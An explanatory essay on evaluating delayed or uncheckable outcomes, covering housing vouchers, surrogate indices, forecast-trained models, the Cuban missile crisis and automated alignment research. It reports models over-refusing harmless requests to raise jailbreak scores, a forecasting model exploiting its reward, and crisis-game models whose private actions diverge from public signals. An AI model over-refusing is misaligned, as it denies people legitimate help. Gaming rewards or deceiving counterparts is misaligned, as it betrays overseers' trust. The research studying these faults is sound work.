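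The removal was worth doing even with a false declaration, because nobody could use the chemicals that were destroyed. But the mission failed to end Syria's chemical attacks, and it is impossible to know whether strikes would have ended them.

Some of the damage came from how politicians described the result. In July 2014 John Kerry, the American secretary of state, said the agreement had got "100 percent of the chemical weapons out", but the inspectors had verified this only for the weapons Syria had declared. The OPCW still words such claims carefully. When the United States, the last member with a declared stockpile, finished destroying it in 2023, the organisation announced the end of all *declared* chemical weapons in the world, and OPCW (2024) repeats that word. The declared weapons did not include the bombs that inspectors found in Syria three years later.

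## Moving families out of poor neighbourhoods, where the outcome takes decades

The most important results of a housing programme for children may not exist for twenty years, whereas the weapons that Assad's government hid from inspectors already existed. If the goal is for the children to earn more as adults, officials have to judge the programme in the meantime by early measures such as test scores, without knowing whether these show real progress towards that goal.

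Moving to Opportunity, an American experiment, tested whether poor families do better after leaving poor neighbourhoods. An earlier programme in Chicago had suggested that they do. Children whose families moved to the suburbs were more likely to finish school and go to college than those who moved within the city. But the suburban families might have differed from the others to begin with, so the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) used a lottery in Moving to Opportunity to rule this out.

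Between 1994 and 1998, 4,604 families joined in Baltimore, Boston, Chicago, Los Angeles and New York. All had children and lived in public or subsidised housing in areas where at least 40% of people were poor. About three quarters gave getting away from gangs and drugs as a main reason for joining. The lottery put each family in one of three groups:

- The experimental group received a voucher towards the rent of a private home, along with help in finding one. For the first year, families could use it only in areas where less than 10% of people were poor.
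- The Section 8 group, named after the ordinary voucher scheme, received a voucher that they could use anywhere.
- The control group received no voucher but could stay in public housing.

Chance alone decided which group each family was in, so the groups were alike on average at the start. Any later difference too large to be due to chance must therefore come from the vouchers.

### What the early evaluations found

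*Moving to Opportunity Interim Impacts Evaluation* (Orr, Feins and colleagues, 2003) compared the groups four to seven years after the families joined. Families who moved with vouchers lived in better homes and felt much safer, and adults in the experimental group suffered less from depression and obesity. But the vouchers had no convincing effect on earnings or employment. Of 58 measures of children's education, only two showed a significant effect, which is no more than chance would produce. The children's schools had hardly changed, since nearly three quarters of those who moved with experimental vouchers were still in the same school district.

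Orr and colleagues wrote that it was "certainly too soon to conclude" that the programme had no effect on outcomes that had not yet changed. They expected that children who left public housing younger might gain more.

*Improved Neighborhoods Don't Raise Academic Achievement*, a 2006 digest from the National Bureau of Economic Research, concluded from the flat test scores that programmes focused only on neighbourhoods cannot solve the problems of poor children. The researchers behind the test-score study were more careful in Education Next's *New Kids on the Block*, writing that the promise of better results had "thus far" not come true. In Third Way's *Moving to Opportunity*, one of the experiment's researchers doubted that concentrated poverty affects earnings or schooling, though he thought it mattered greatly in other ways. HUD's final evaluation, in 2011, again found no effect on the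 children's earnings.

### Children who moved young and children who moved as teenagers

*The Effects of Exposure to Better Neighborhoods on Children* (Chetty, Hendren and Katz, 2016) linked the families to federal tax records up to 2012. It separated children who were under 13 at the time of the lottery from those aged 13 to 18.

Only 48% of the younger children in the experimental group were in families that used the voucher. These families may have been more determined than those who didn't use it, so the fair comparison is between everyone offered a voucher and everyone in the control group. In their mid-twenties, the younger children in the experimental group earned $1,624 a year more than the control group's average of $11,270. If the offer affected only those who moved, their average gain was about twice as large, which Chetty and colleagues estimate at $3,477, or 31%. The 95% confidence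 interval is about $700 to $6,300, so a gain is likely but its size is very uncertain.

The offer also raised the share of younger children who attended college between ages 18 and 20 from 16.5% to 19%. For teenagers, it lowered the share by 4.3 percentage points, a drop unlikely to be due to chance. Teenagers offered the voucher later earned $967 less a year, though this difference could easily be due to chance.

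Children who move can lose friends and familiar surroundings, and a 15-year-old has only about three years of childhood left in which to benefit from the new place, compared with about ten for an eight-year-old. Chetty and colleagues found that this explanation fits the results, but the experiment can't prove it, because a child's age at the move determines the number of years left. Moving may instead do more harm at 15 than at 8.

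### Why the early results misled

The answer depended on which children the researchers looked at and when. This table gives Chetty and colleagues' estimates of how the offer of an experimental voucher changed yearly earnings. The standard error measures how far off an estimate typically is by chance, and an effect smaller than about two standard errors could easily be due to chance.

| Children included | Years of earnings data | Effect on yearly earnings | Standard error |
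|---|---|---|---|
| All, at ages 16 to 21 | 2008 | −$286 | $411 |
| All, at 24 or older | 2008 | −$237 | $757 |
| Under 13 at the lottery, at 24 or older | 2008 | +$1,841 | $1,340 |
| All, at 24 or older | 2008–2012 | +$303 | $578 |
| Under 13 at the lottery, at 24 or older | 2008–2012 | +$1,624 | $662 |

The 2011 evaluation used data like those in the first row. Many young people are still studying at the ages in that row, and the younger children's advantage appeared only after they had started work. The third row shows that the 2008 records already contained a gain of about the final size, but it was estimated from only 552 observations, too few to distinguish it from chance.

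Early measures understated the benefit to younger children and overstated it for teenagers. The younger children's behaviour improved at first, but that gain faded over the next decade, and their test scores did not improve. They still earned more as adults. The teenagers committed less crime in the first three years but were later less likely to attend college. Studies of preschool programmes such as Head Start have also found benefits that fade during childhood and return in adulthood.

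Dropping such vouchers because of the early results might have been an expensive mistake for a government. Chetty and colleagues estimate that a family with two young children would pay about $22,400 in extra taxes, in present value, while the help with moving cost $3,783 per family. They also estimate that a child's lifetime earnings would rise by $302,000, but this is itself a prediction from an early measure, because it assumes that the 31% advantage seen in the children's twenties lasts for their whole working lives.

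### Criticism and later evidence

Researchers had already searched the data for effects by sex, race and city. Someone who tests enough subgroups will find an effect by chance, so the result for younger children could have been due to chance too. Chetty and colleagues answered that they had chosen the split by age beforehand, because a separate study of five million families had suggested it. They also used a computer to reassign the vouchers at random 5,000 times. Fewer than 1% of these simulated lotteries produced a subgroup with results as strong as the real ones on all five main outcomes.

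This is good evidence that the vouchers helped the younger children in some way, but the evidence on earnings alone is weaker. If the experimental voucher had no effect on individual earnings in any subgroup, there would still be an 11% chance of results at least this strong, according to a single test covering all the subgroups. For household income, which includes a spouse's earnings, the chance was 0.9%.

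According to *Leveraging the Social Determinants of Health*, Ronald Kessler and colleagues reported in 2014 on teenagers who had been eight or younger at the time of the lottery. Compared with boys in the control group, boys in the experimental group had about twice the odds of depression and three times the odds of conduct disorder, a pattern of aggressive or rule-breaking behaviour. Yet Chetty and colleagues found that the same voucher raised the later earnings of boys who moved young. Whether the programme succeeded for boys therefore depends partly on how someone weighs higher earnings against depression and conduct disorder in adolescence.

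Evidence from outside the experiment is mostly supportive. When Chicago demolished some of its public housing, families had to leave. Jacob (2004) found that this did not improve the children's school results. Chyn (2018), in *Moved to Opportunity*, followed displaced children into adulthood and found that they earned about 16% more than children from nearby buildings that were left standing. A Chicago voucher lottery for families in private housing did little for their children, but families often use such vouchers to rent a better home in the same neighbourhood.

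### The surrogate index

Researchers and funders are rarely willing to wait a decade or more for results, as *How developmental neuroscience can help address the problem of child poverty* points out. Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang proposed a way to estimate them sooner by combining several early measures into one prediction, which they call a surrogate index:

1. Find older records that contain both the early measures and the long-run outcome.
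2. Use them to work out how to predict the outcome from the early measures.
3. Apply the prediction to everyone in the new experiment.
4. Subtract the average prediction for the untreated group from the average for the treated group.

Suppose older records show that people who have a job 18 months after a training course work for 70% of the next nine years, and people who don't have one work for 40%. In a new experiment, 60% of the trained group and 50% of the untrained group have a job at 18 months. The predicted share of time in work is 58% for the trained group (0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 40) and 55% for the untrained group. The estimated long-run effect is therefore 3 percentage points, and researchers can calculate this estimate more than seven years before they can measure the effect itself.

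The method depends on an assumption called surrogacy. Let *W* be 1 for treated people and 0 for untreated people, *S* the early measures, *X* what was known about each person beforehand, and *Y* the long-run outcome. The assumption is

*Y* ⊥ *W* | *S*, *X*

This means that once we know *S* and *X*, also knowing *W* doesn't help us predict *Y*. In the example, if a trained person and an untrained person have the same background and are both in work at 18 months, they must have the same prospects afterwards. The treatment can affect the long-run outcome only through the early measures.

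*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) lists two further requirements. The treated and untreated groups must be comparable, which a lottery ensures, and the early measures must predict the outcome equally well in the old and new data. A recession could change how well an early job predicts later work. The method also needs past cases with a known outcome, and anyone looking for early measures of AI safety would have none.

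Athey and colleagues tested the index on GAIN, a job-training programme in California that assigned people at random and had nine years of employment records. The index, calculated from employment in the first year and a half, closely matched the programme's measured effect on average employment over the nine years. Its standard errors were 35% smaller, because it leaves out later ups and downs unrelated to the training. This was a favourable case, since early and later employment are the same kind of outcome, while test scores and adult earnings are much less alike.

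### When surrogacy fails

A treatment can affect the outcome in ways that the early measures miss. If the course in the example also taught a skill that raised everyone's chance of later employment by 5 percentage points, the true effect would be 8 points, but the index would still give 3.

In Moving to Opportunity, the voucher barely changed the younger children's test scores or teenage earnings, so an index built on those would have predicted almost no gain for them. College records would have predicted a larger gain, but still too small a one. Chetty and colleagues projected each child's earnings at 31 from the average earnings of people who had gone to the same college, or to none. By this measure the voucher was worth $687 a year, less than half the $1,624 that the children were already gaining in their twenties. Most of them never went to college, so much of the benefit must have reached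 them in other ways.

Surrogacy can also fail when a hidden factor affects both the early measures and the outcome, even if a programme's whole effect passes through the early measures. For example, determined people find jobs sooner and keep them longer. Part of the link between early jobs and later employment in older records would then be due to determination, and an index based on those records would overestimate the benefit of a programme that simply placed people in jobs. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes an extreme case, the surrogate paradox, in which a change improves the early measure but worsens the outcome. An app that sends more notifications, for instance, might get more visits this month but lose users over the year.

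Companies can test surrogate indices more easily because their "long run" is short. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) compared the index with results after two months in 200 experiments at Netflix. The two agreed about 95% of the time on whether a change had a significant effect. That figure overstates how well the index works, because most changes had no significant effect by either method. If Netflix had relied on the index, the two-month results would have supported 79% of the changes it approved, and it would have approved only 65% of the changes that those results supported.

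Combining the measures still seems better than using them raw. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), a combined index gave almost the same effect after the first month as customers' actual revenue did over 18 months. Targeting customers by their revenue in the first one to six months did no detectably better than the company's existing practice.

### Training models on forecasts

Forecasts also have delayed outcomes, but a developer can choose questions that resolve within days. The developer can avoid waiting altogether by asking a language model to forecast events that happened after its training text ends, since the answers are already known.

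The usual measure is the Brier score, (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the forecast probability, *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening. A forecaster who says 0.7 scores 0.09 if it happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, which averages 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. A forecaster who says 1 scores 0 if it happens and 1 if it doesn't, which averages 0.30. Any forecast other than 0.7 does worse on average, so the score rewards honesty about uncertainty. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) warns that rewarding a right answer with 1 and a wrong one with 0, which lacks this incentive, is likely to produce overconfident models.

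In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), researchers trained a fairly small model, with 14 billion parameters, using the negative Brier score as its reward. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that early experiments of this kind improved Brier scores by 5 to 10%. After enough training, however, models may drift towards forecasts near 0% or 100%, which is probably a sign that they have stopped searching and reasoning properly.

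*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) used about 50,000 questions, many of which asked for a name or other short answer as well as a probability. When the Brier score was the only reward, a model gained little from a correct guess made with low confidence, so it often answered "Unknown". Adding a reward for correct answers cut "Unknown" responses to about 4% and improved accuracy.

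When a model trains on past events, the answers may have leaked into its training text. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, therefore recommends testing models on questions that were still open during training. *FutureWorld* (2026) avoids the problem by training on live questions and rewarding the model when the answers arrive. Its researchers trained a model for eight consecutive days and tested each day's saved copy on the same 500 questions. They report that performance improved over the period.

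Many questions stay open for weeks, and a good forecaster changes the forecast as news comes in. *AlphaBet* (2026) adds up the scores for forecasts of the same event on successive dates, and proves that giving the best available probability on every date earns the highest expected total. This rewards a model for updating well, but none of the forecasts can be scored until the outcome is known.

Basing the reward on a real outcome does not prevent reward hacking either. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) had a model predict which of two research ideas would work better. With reinforcement learning alone, the model consistently exploited the reward and left its reasoning incomplete, so the researchers had to train it on examples of written-out reasoning first.

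In October 2025, superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, were still ahead of the best language model on the Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench. Their Brier score was 0.081, against the model's 0.101 (lower is better). The institute projected that models would catch up around the end of 2026. Models have improved a lot since the October comparison, so the gap may already have closed. But models trained specifically to forecast have had few tests against skilled people. According to the August 2026 survey, nobody had yet tried the model trained on news questions in an expert tournament or with real money.

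### What a resolved forecast leaves out

A forecast can be right without showing which policy is best. Suppose a hospital gives a drug to all its severely ill patients and nobody else. The drug cuts their death rate from 40% to 30%, while 5% of the mildly ill patients die. A model trained only on who got the drug and who died would forecast a 30% risk of death with the drug and 5% without it. Both forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but a doctor who took them as advice would withhold a drug that saves lives.

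More resolved cases would not correct this, because the records never show what happens to a severely ill patient without the drug. *Narrow Decision Models* gives a simpler example, in which a system sends each message to one department. The result shows whether that was the right department, but if it wasn't, the result doesn't show which one was.

Moving to Opportunity could show whether vouchers helped because it had a control group. The younger children offered vouchers earned about $12,900 a year in their mid-twenties, compared with $11,270 in the control group. Someone who had correctly forecast the first figure in 1994 would still have needed the second to show that the vouchers helped.

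A hospital or a housing department can hold a lottery because it makes the same kind of decision many times. A government deciding how to respond to missiles in Cuba makes that decision once, so it can never see how the alternatives would have turned out.

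## Settling the Cuban missile crisis, where neither can be checked

In October 1962 an American spy plane photographed sites in Cuba where Soviet troops were installing nuclear missiles that could reach Washington. President John F. Kennedy wanted the missiles removed without a nuclear war, and within two weeks the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to withdraw them. The two countries avoided war, but this alone does not show that Kennedy decided well. During the crisis, nobody could reliably tell whether a move had brought a settlement nearer.

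Kennedy secretly recorded many of his meetings with a group of advisers called ExComm, so historians know a good deal about their disagreements. At first the main question was whether to bomb the missile sites or blockade the island. Robert Kennedy, the attorney general and the president's brother, kept a handwritten tally of who favoured "Strike" and who favoured "Blockade". The National Security Archive (2012), a research group that collects declassified documents, has published the tally. An air strike might destroy the missiles before Soviet crews could use them, but it would kill Soviet soldiers, and the air force could not promise to hit every missile. A blockade would keep out further weapons and allow time for talks, but it would leave the existing missiles in place. The president chose the blockade and announced it on 22 October.

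On 26 October Khrushchev offered to withdraw the missiles if the United States promised not to invade Cuba. The next day he publicly demanded that it also remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey. In that day's recordings, President Kennedy argues that most people would think this a fair trade, while several advisers object that America's allies would feel betrayed. That evening Robert Kennedy met the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, and offered a public promise not to invade and a secret promise about Turkey. The Jupiters would leave in "four or five months", according to the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington. Khrushchev announced the following day that he would withdraw the missiles.

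### Moves that nobody could grade

Khrushchev's second letter looked like a setback because it demanded more than his first. But it proposed the trade that helped to end the crisis a day later, so it may have brought a settlement nearer. The signs during the blockade were mixed too. Soviet ships carrying weapons turned back, while crews in Cuba hurried to get the missiles ready.

The submarine B-59 is a more alarming case. The US Navy dropped practice depth charges to signal Soviet submarines to surface, a procedure Kennedy and his advisers had discussed. On 27 October B-59 surfaced with its batteries exhausted, carrying a nuclear torpedo that the Americans did not know about.

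According to the National Security Archive (2022), American aircraft flew 20 to 30 metres above the submarine, shone searchlights on it and fired past it. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war had begun. He called for an urgent dive and the nuclear torpedo, but a signalling officer was blocking the stairway down. Vasily Arkhipov, a senior officer on board, saw that the Americans were signalling rather than attacking, and calmed Savitsky. The order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo. As far as the American sailors could tell, they had made progress, because they had followed the procedure and a submarine had surfaced.

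The witnesses disagree about the details. In the National Security Archive's translation of his account, Vadim Orlov, who ran B-59's radio intercept unit, places Savitsky's outburst before the submarine surfaced. The story of the blocked stairway comes from Ryurik Ketov, who commanded a different submarine.

### How little one peaceful ending proves

The peaceful outcome is weak evidence that Kennedy's policy was safe. Suppose a historian thinks the policy was equally likely to have been fairly safe, with a 95% chance of peace rather than war, or reckless, with a 67% chance of peace. After seeing peace, the historian should lower the probability that it was reckless from 50% to 0.67 / (0.67 + 0.95), or about 41%. If ten such crises had all ended peacefully under the same policy, the probability would fall to about 3%, but Kennedy faced only one. Even if the historian knew the exact risk of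 the blockade, the risk of the air strike would still be unknown, because the crisis had no control group.

American forces checked part of the result by counting the missiles as Soviet ships carried them home. But the National Security Archive's *Cuban Missile Crisis @ 60* (2022) reports that Soviet nuclear warheads were in Cuba from 4 October to 1 December and that American intelligence never detected them during that time. Khrushchev had promised to remove the weapons that Kennedy called offensive. According to the Miami Herald, he had not disclosed 98 tactical warheads meant for use against an invasion force.

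Kennedy lifted the blockade on 20 November, while these warheads were still on the island. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the Soviet envoy Anastas Mikoyan told Fidel Castro two days later that Cuba could not keep them, citing a Soviet law he had invented. As in Syria, the Americans had checked only the weapons they knew about.

Besides removing the missiles, Kennedy wanted to keep America's allies together and discourage Khrushchev from trying something similar elsewhere, and people disagree about how much these other aims should count. Khrushchev himself was unsure how to judge the outcome. Two days after the settlement he asked the Czechoslovak leader how one should "assess the result", according to the National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis @60* (2022). Castro reacted with "a great indignation".

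### How later disclosures changed the verdict

For 25 years the public judged the settlement without knowing its terms. Kennedy told three former presidents that he had made no deal over Turkey. He also secretly edited a magazine article that portrayed Khrushchev as having simply "blinked", according to the National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis Cover-Up* (2022). Although he had just traded bases himself, Kennedy added a line accusing Adlai Stevenson, the ambassador to the United Nations, of wanting "a Munich" because Stevenson had suggested such a trade.

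Robert Kennedy's diary described the deal, but Theodore Sorensen, a former aide to the president, cut that part before the diary appeared as *Thirteen Days* in 1969. Transcripts of the recordings began to come out in 1987, and Sorensen admitted the cut two years later. Until then, anyone who believed the public story would have concluded that threats alone had worked. Even a Pentagon study written soon after the crisis reached the wrong conclusions because its writers did not know about the deal.

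The tactical warheads became widely known in 1992, when the Soviet general Anatoly Gribkov spoke about them at a conference in Havana. Their presence in Cuba makes the advice to attack look much more dangerous, especially if an invasion had followed the air strike. It doesn't show how an attack would have ended, because the National Security Archive notes that historians are still puzzled about who could have ordered the warheads' use. One Soviet commander, Beloborodov, later said that "only madmen" could have started a nuclear war.

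Historians have drawn very different conclusions. Arthur Schlesinger, who had worked for Kennedy, wrote in 1965 that the president's handling of the crisis was "brilliantly controlled". Dean Acheson, who had advised an air strike, attributed the result to "plain dumb luck". Martin Sherwin, in *Gambling with Armageddon* (2020), also attributed much of the result to luck, using B-59 as a central example.

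Sheldon Stern, a historian who spent years studying the recordings, argues on the History News Network that they show *Thirteen Days* is not reliable history. In his books, Stern holds Kennedy partly responsible for the crisis because of his secret campaign against Castro, but credits him with repeatedly resisting advice that could have led to war. That resistance is a better argument for Kennedy than the peaceful ending, because it reflects what he knew and how he reasoned, though it can't establish that he judged Khrushchev correctly.

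### Judging a decision by its result

People find it hard to ignore how a decision turned out. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave participants all the information the decision-maker had and varied only the result. In one case, a 55-year-old man with a heart condition could have an operation that would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. His physician decided to go ahead with it.

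Twenty students rated such decisions on a scale from −3, for incorrect and inexcusable, to 3, for clearly correct. The average rating for this one was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. The researchers asked eight of the students whether outcomes should count. Seven said no, but those seven had given higher ratings after good outcomes. Twenty students is a small sample, but Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) found the bias again with 692 people in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*.

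In another of Baron and Hershey's experiments, participants learned the result of the option not taken, which historians of the missile crisis don't know. A man could choose between $200 for certain and an 80% chance of $300. When he took the $200, participants rated his decision 15.1 on a scale from −30 to 30 if they learned that the gamble would have lost, and 9.3 if they learned that it would have won, though his reasoning was the same in both cases. Learning how one air strike would have ended could mislead historians in the same way, since it would show only one possible outcome.

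A good outcome can even make a worse decision look better. In the last experiment, 111 students read about someone who drew a card from each of two decks, winning $20 for red and nothing for black. One deck was half red, and the other, the "mystery" deck, had an unknown mixture. In one version, the person drew from the mystery deck first and then switched. Switching makes sense after a black card, which suggests that the mystery deck has few red ones, but not after a red card. Yet when the person lost both draws, and so had good reason to switch, 12 students became less willing to let them make later choices and 3 became more willing. When the person won both, and so had reason to stay with the mystery deck, 1 student became less willing and 13 became more willing.

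Baron and Hershey accept that outcomes are useful evidence when a judge doesn't know what the decision-maker knew. The public lacked that knowledge in 1962. Historians have the recordings, so they can rely less on the outcome.

### Holding people responsible for results or for process

Organisations still have to judge people who make uncertain decisions. The research laboratories Ouchi described relied on shared values, but intelligence agencies also have to answer to politicians who don't trust each other. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, point out that these agencies get blamed for both missed threats and false alarms, even when nobody could have predicted the event.

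An alternative is to judge how people reach their decisions. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) reviews laboratory studies that mostly favour this. People who expected to explain their methods were less likely to keep investing in failing projects and gave more realistic probabilities. But participants in most of these studies were not told which methods the evaluators liked, so they had to think broadly to be ready for any criticism. Employees usually know which methods their managers approve of, and may follow them even when they are poor.

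Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, tested both approaches for ten months with 1,850 volunteers, who forecast political events such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile. The volunteers all had the same training and were randomly assigned to answer for their accuracy, their process or both.

The process score ran from 0 to 100. Half came from measures of effort, such as how often people updated their forecasts and how many links they included, and half came from other forecasters' ratings of how useful their written reasons were. Chang and colleagues averaged the forecasts within each group and calculated a Brier score. Their version adds the squared errors for every possible answer, so it runs from 0 to 2, and a forecast of 50% on every yes-or-no question would score 0.5.

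| What people answered for | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Process | 0.330 |
| Process and accuracy equally | 0.297 |
| Accuracy | 0.277 |

Forecasters held accountable for accuracy did best, by a modest margin that grew over time. Those held accountable for their process were better at sharing knowledge, and their explanations helped others improve. A separate group that was not held accountable for either scored 0.411, but Chang and colleagues had not assigned people to it at random.

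This doesn't mean presidents should be judged by results, because the forecasters' questions were answered within months. Even the process score depended on such answers. The researchers chose its measures of effort by checking which habits went with accurate forecasts in the previous three years of the tournament. There have been too few nuclear crises to validate a process score for them this way.

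A government could still score its advisers on smaller questions, such as whether Soviet ships would turn back the next day. That would show which advisers understood the Soviet navy, but not whether the blockade was a better choice than the strike.

### Winning at Diplomacy

The board game Diplomacy has some of the difficulties of a real crisis. Seven players, each controlling a European power before the First World War, negotiate in private and may break their promises. But completion can be checked, because the rules define victory as control of 18 of the map's 34 supply centres. Counting centres during the game also gives a rough measure of progress, though the other players may unite against someone who gets far ahead.

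Developers can measure how well an AI system plays the board game Diplomacy. In 2022 Meta's Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league. Its average score was more than double that of the human players, and it ranked in the top 10% of those who had played more than one game. Nobody could score Kennedy's handling of the missile crisis this way, because it happened only once and there was no agreed definition of winning.

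### Frontier models in simulated crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Against the other models, Claude Sonnet 4 won 8 of its 12 games, GPT-5.2 won 6 and Gemini 3 Flash won 4. GPT-5.2 lost all 4 of its games without a deadline but won 6 of the 8 with one. The companies that made these models have all since released stronger ones.

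Researchers can use a simulation like this to check how models behave. Gemini's actions, for example, matched its signals only about half the time, compared with nearly three quarters for the other two models. After a nuclear threat or attack, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time. No model in any game chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a minimal one to surrender, whereas Kennedy made two concessions in one evening.

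The win rates are much weaker evidence of whether a model would handle a real crisis well. Every game was won either by knockout or by whoever was ahead at the end, so the scoring could not count a compromise as a success for both sides. A researcher could replay a crisis many times, with a blockade in some games and an air strike in others, to observe alternatives that historians can't, but the replies would come from another model rather than from Khrushchev.

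The designer also has to decide how often accidents and misunderstandings happen. Payne's simulation represented them by occasionally replacing a chosen action with a more violent one. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because of this rule. In a real crisis, nobody knows the chance of an accident like the one that nearly happened on B-59.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) contains 151 scenarios about nuclear policy but supplies no correct answers, partly because experts disagree. The researchers varied the country and the wording, and put each version to eight models five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. In 2025 some of the same researchers had tested models on foreign policy more broadly and found that the models' advice differed widely and depended on which country they were advising.

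In the new study's escalation scenarios, the share of answers choosing a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for Baidu's ERNIE to 23% for Zhipu's GLM. The average was 31% when models advised North Korea and about 10% when they advised the United States. This difference is not necessarily bias, because countries have different nuclear strategies.

Repeating a question is a more useful check, because a model's advice should not depend on chance. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation prompts. For 24% of these prompts, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Advice this inconsistent is unreliable, whatever the right answer is. But consistency does not make advice good. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation, and it also chose to use nuclear weapons most often, in 1.9% of its answers.

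The fixed list of options was another limit, since it left out private messages and conditional offers. When Jensen and colleagues repeated some of the questions with "None of the above" added, models chose it in 14 of 24 answers about arms control, and each time they proposed conditional cooperation, much as Kennedy and Khrushchev had done.

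## Automating alignment research, where scores rise but safety cannot be confirmed

AI alignment researchers try to get AI systems to do what people intend, and they have many ways to score their progress. For example, they can measure how often a model lies under pressure, change its training and see whether it lies less. They can't confirm that a model is safe, because one that passes every available test may still behave badly in a situation that no test covers. Alignment research is therefore like removing security flaws, in that people can check progress but not completion. AI systems now do some of this research themselves, and they are very good at raising scores.

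### Ten faults that researchers can score

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents work on ten known faults in small language models. The faults included deception (stating something the model otherwise treats as false), sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief), jailbreaks (obeying a disguised harmful request) and prompt injection (obeying an instruction hidden in a document). Each fault already had public benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions with a scoring method.

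Five copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, which Chen and colleagues call automated alignment researchers, worked on each fault for up to 48 hours:

1. Other AI agents surveyed the published research.
2. Each automated researcher chose a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any result.
3. A separate copy of Claude read the code and rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied a stronger model's answers.
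4. An approved method trained a model of 2 to 7 billion parameters for about half an hour.
5. A separate program scored the trained model and posted the result where all five researchers could see it.

The aim was to close the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect one. On a single benchmark, the share of the gap closed is

(score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

If the untrained model scores 0.60 and training raises this to 0.80, the method has closed half the gap. Each fault had three to five benchmarks, and the overall score was the geometric mean of the shares. For three benchmarks, this is the cube root of their product. Unlike an ordinary average, it falls to zero if any benchmark fails to improve:

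| Share of the gap closed on three benchmarks | Ordinary average | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50%, 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 90%, 50%, 10% | 50% | 36% |
| 90%, 60%, 0% | 50% | 0% |

Scores rose for all ten faults. The best method closed 82% of the gap for deception but only 26% for sycophancy.

A model can become safer by becoming less useful, so Chen and colleagues also tested general knowledge, arithmetic and the ability to follow instructions. They rejected a method only if a drop was too large to be due to chance. With 200 or 300 questions per test, a method could pass despite a drop of about 11 points, so the check ruled out a collapse in ability but not a noticeable loss. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten faults, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them.

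### Whether the gains carried over

A method might raise the scores without changing how a model behaves elsewhere. Chen and colleagues therefore hid one benchmark for each fault from the automated researchers. On all ten, the model trained with the highest-scoring method did better than the untrained model. The gains also carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

Petri was a harder test. One AI model invents a scenario to provoke bad behaviour, and another rates the severity of the tested model's worst behaviour from 1 to 10. For prompt injection, the best method cut the average rating from 8.7 to 2.1. For deception, the best method cut the average only from 7.5 to about 5.7, although it had closed 82% of the gap on the benchmarks.

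Chen and colleagues ranked the methods by benchmark score, and most of this improvement came in the lower half of the ranking. A method near the middle rated 5.4 for deception, no worse than the winner, and 2.5 for prompt injection. The benchmark score was therefore a useful check on progress up to about the middle of the ranking and a poor one after that. There may have been nothing more to learn from the benchmarks, or models this small may not be able to behave much better. Chen and colleagues tested only four methods for each of two faults, so slow but steady improvement is also possible.

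The number of benchmarks each team worked on mattered a great deal. One team of automated researchers worked on prompt injection with a single benchmark and closed 71% of the gap on it. The same method closed only 2% of the gap on a second prompt injection benchmark and made the model 12% worse on a third. Three more teams each worked on one jailbreak benchmark, and their winning methods gave almost no average improvement on the others.

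Choosing the safest model by its jailbreak score alone would also have meant picking a nearly useless one, because models could raise that score by refusing more requests of every kind. On one jailbreak benchmark, the methods that Chen and colleagues rejected for refusing too many harmless requests had closed 80% of the gap, compared with 29% for the methods they accepted. One of the rejected models complied with only 6% of harmless requests.

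Chen and colleagues also tried the approach on a much stronger model. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours designing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, using Petri ratings for all ten faults as the score. The trained model reached 65%, while the released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, reached 72%. The winning data contained only about 2,400 examples. But Petri ratings were used both to guide the search and to measure the result, so the 65% is weaker evidence than a gain on a test the search had not used.

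### The comparison with 28 human researchers

For seven of the faults, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety research proposed 30 training methods. They could spend up to eight hours on each idea. For all seven, the automated researchers found a method that beat the best human idea, taking 6.4 hours on average.

The people, however, submitted written proposals without seeing a score or having a chance to revise, while the automated researchers tried about 150 methods for each fault and kept the best. Because the scores are noisy, the best of 150 is partly luck. For three of the seven faults, no human idea both passed the ability check and scored above zero, so the automated researchers had little to beat. On the other four, they took an average of 8.6 hours to beat the best human idea. Chen and colleagues say this is not a direct comparison. It does show that automated researchers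 can supply promising methods cheaply, at about $4 an hour in model charges compared with the $150 an hour paid to the people.

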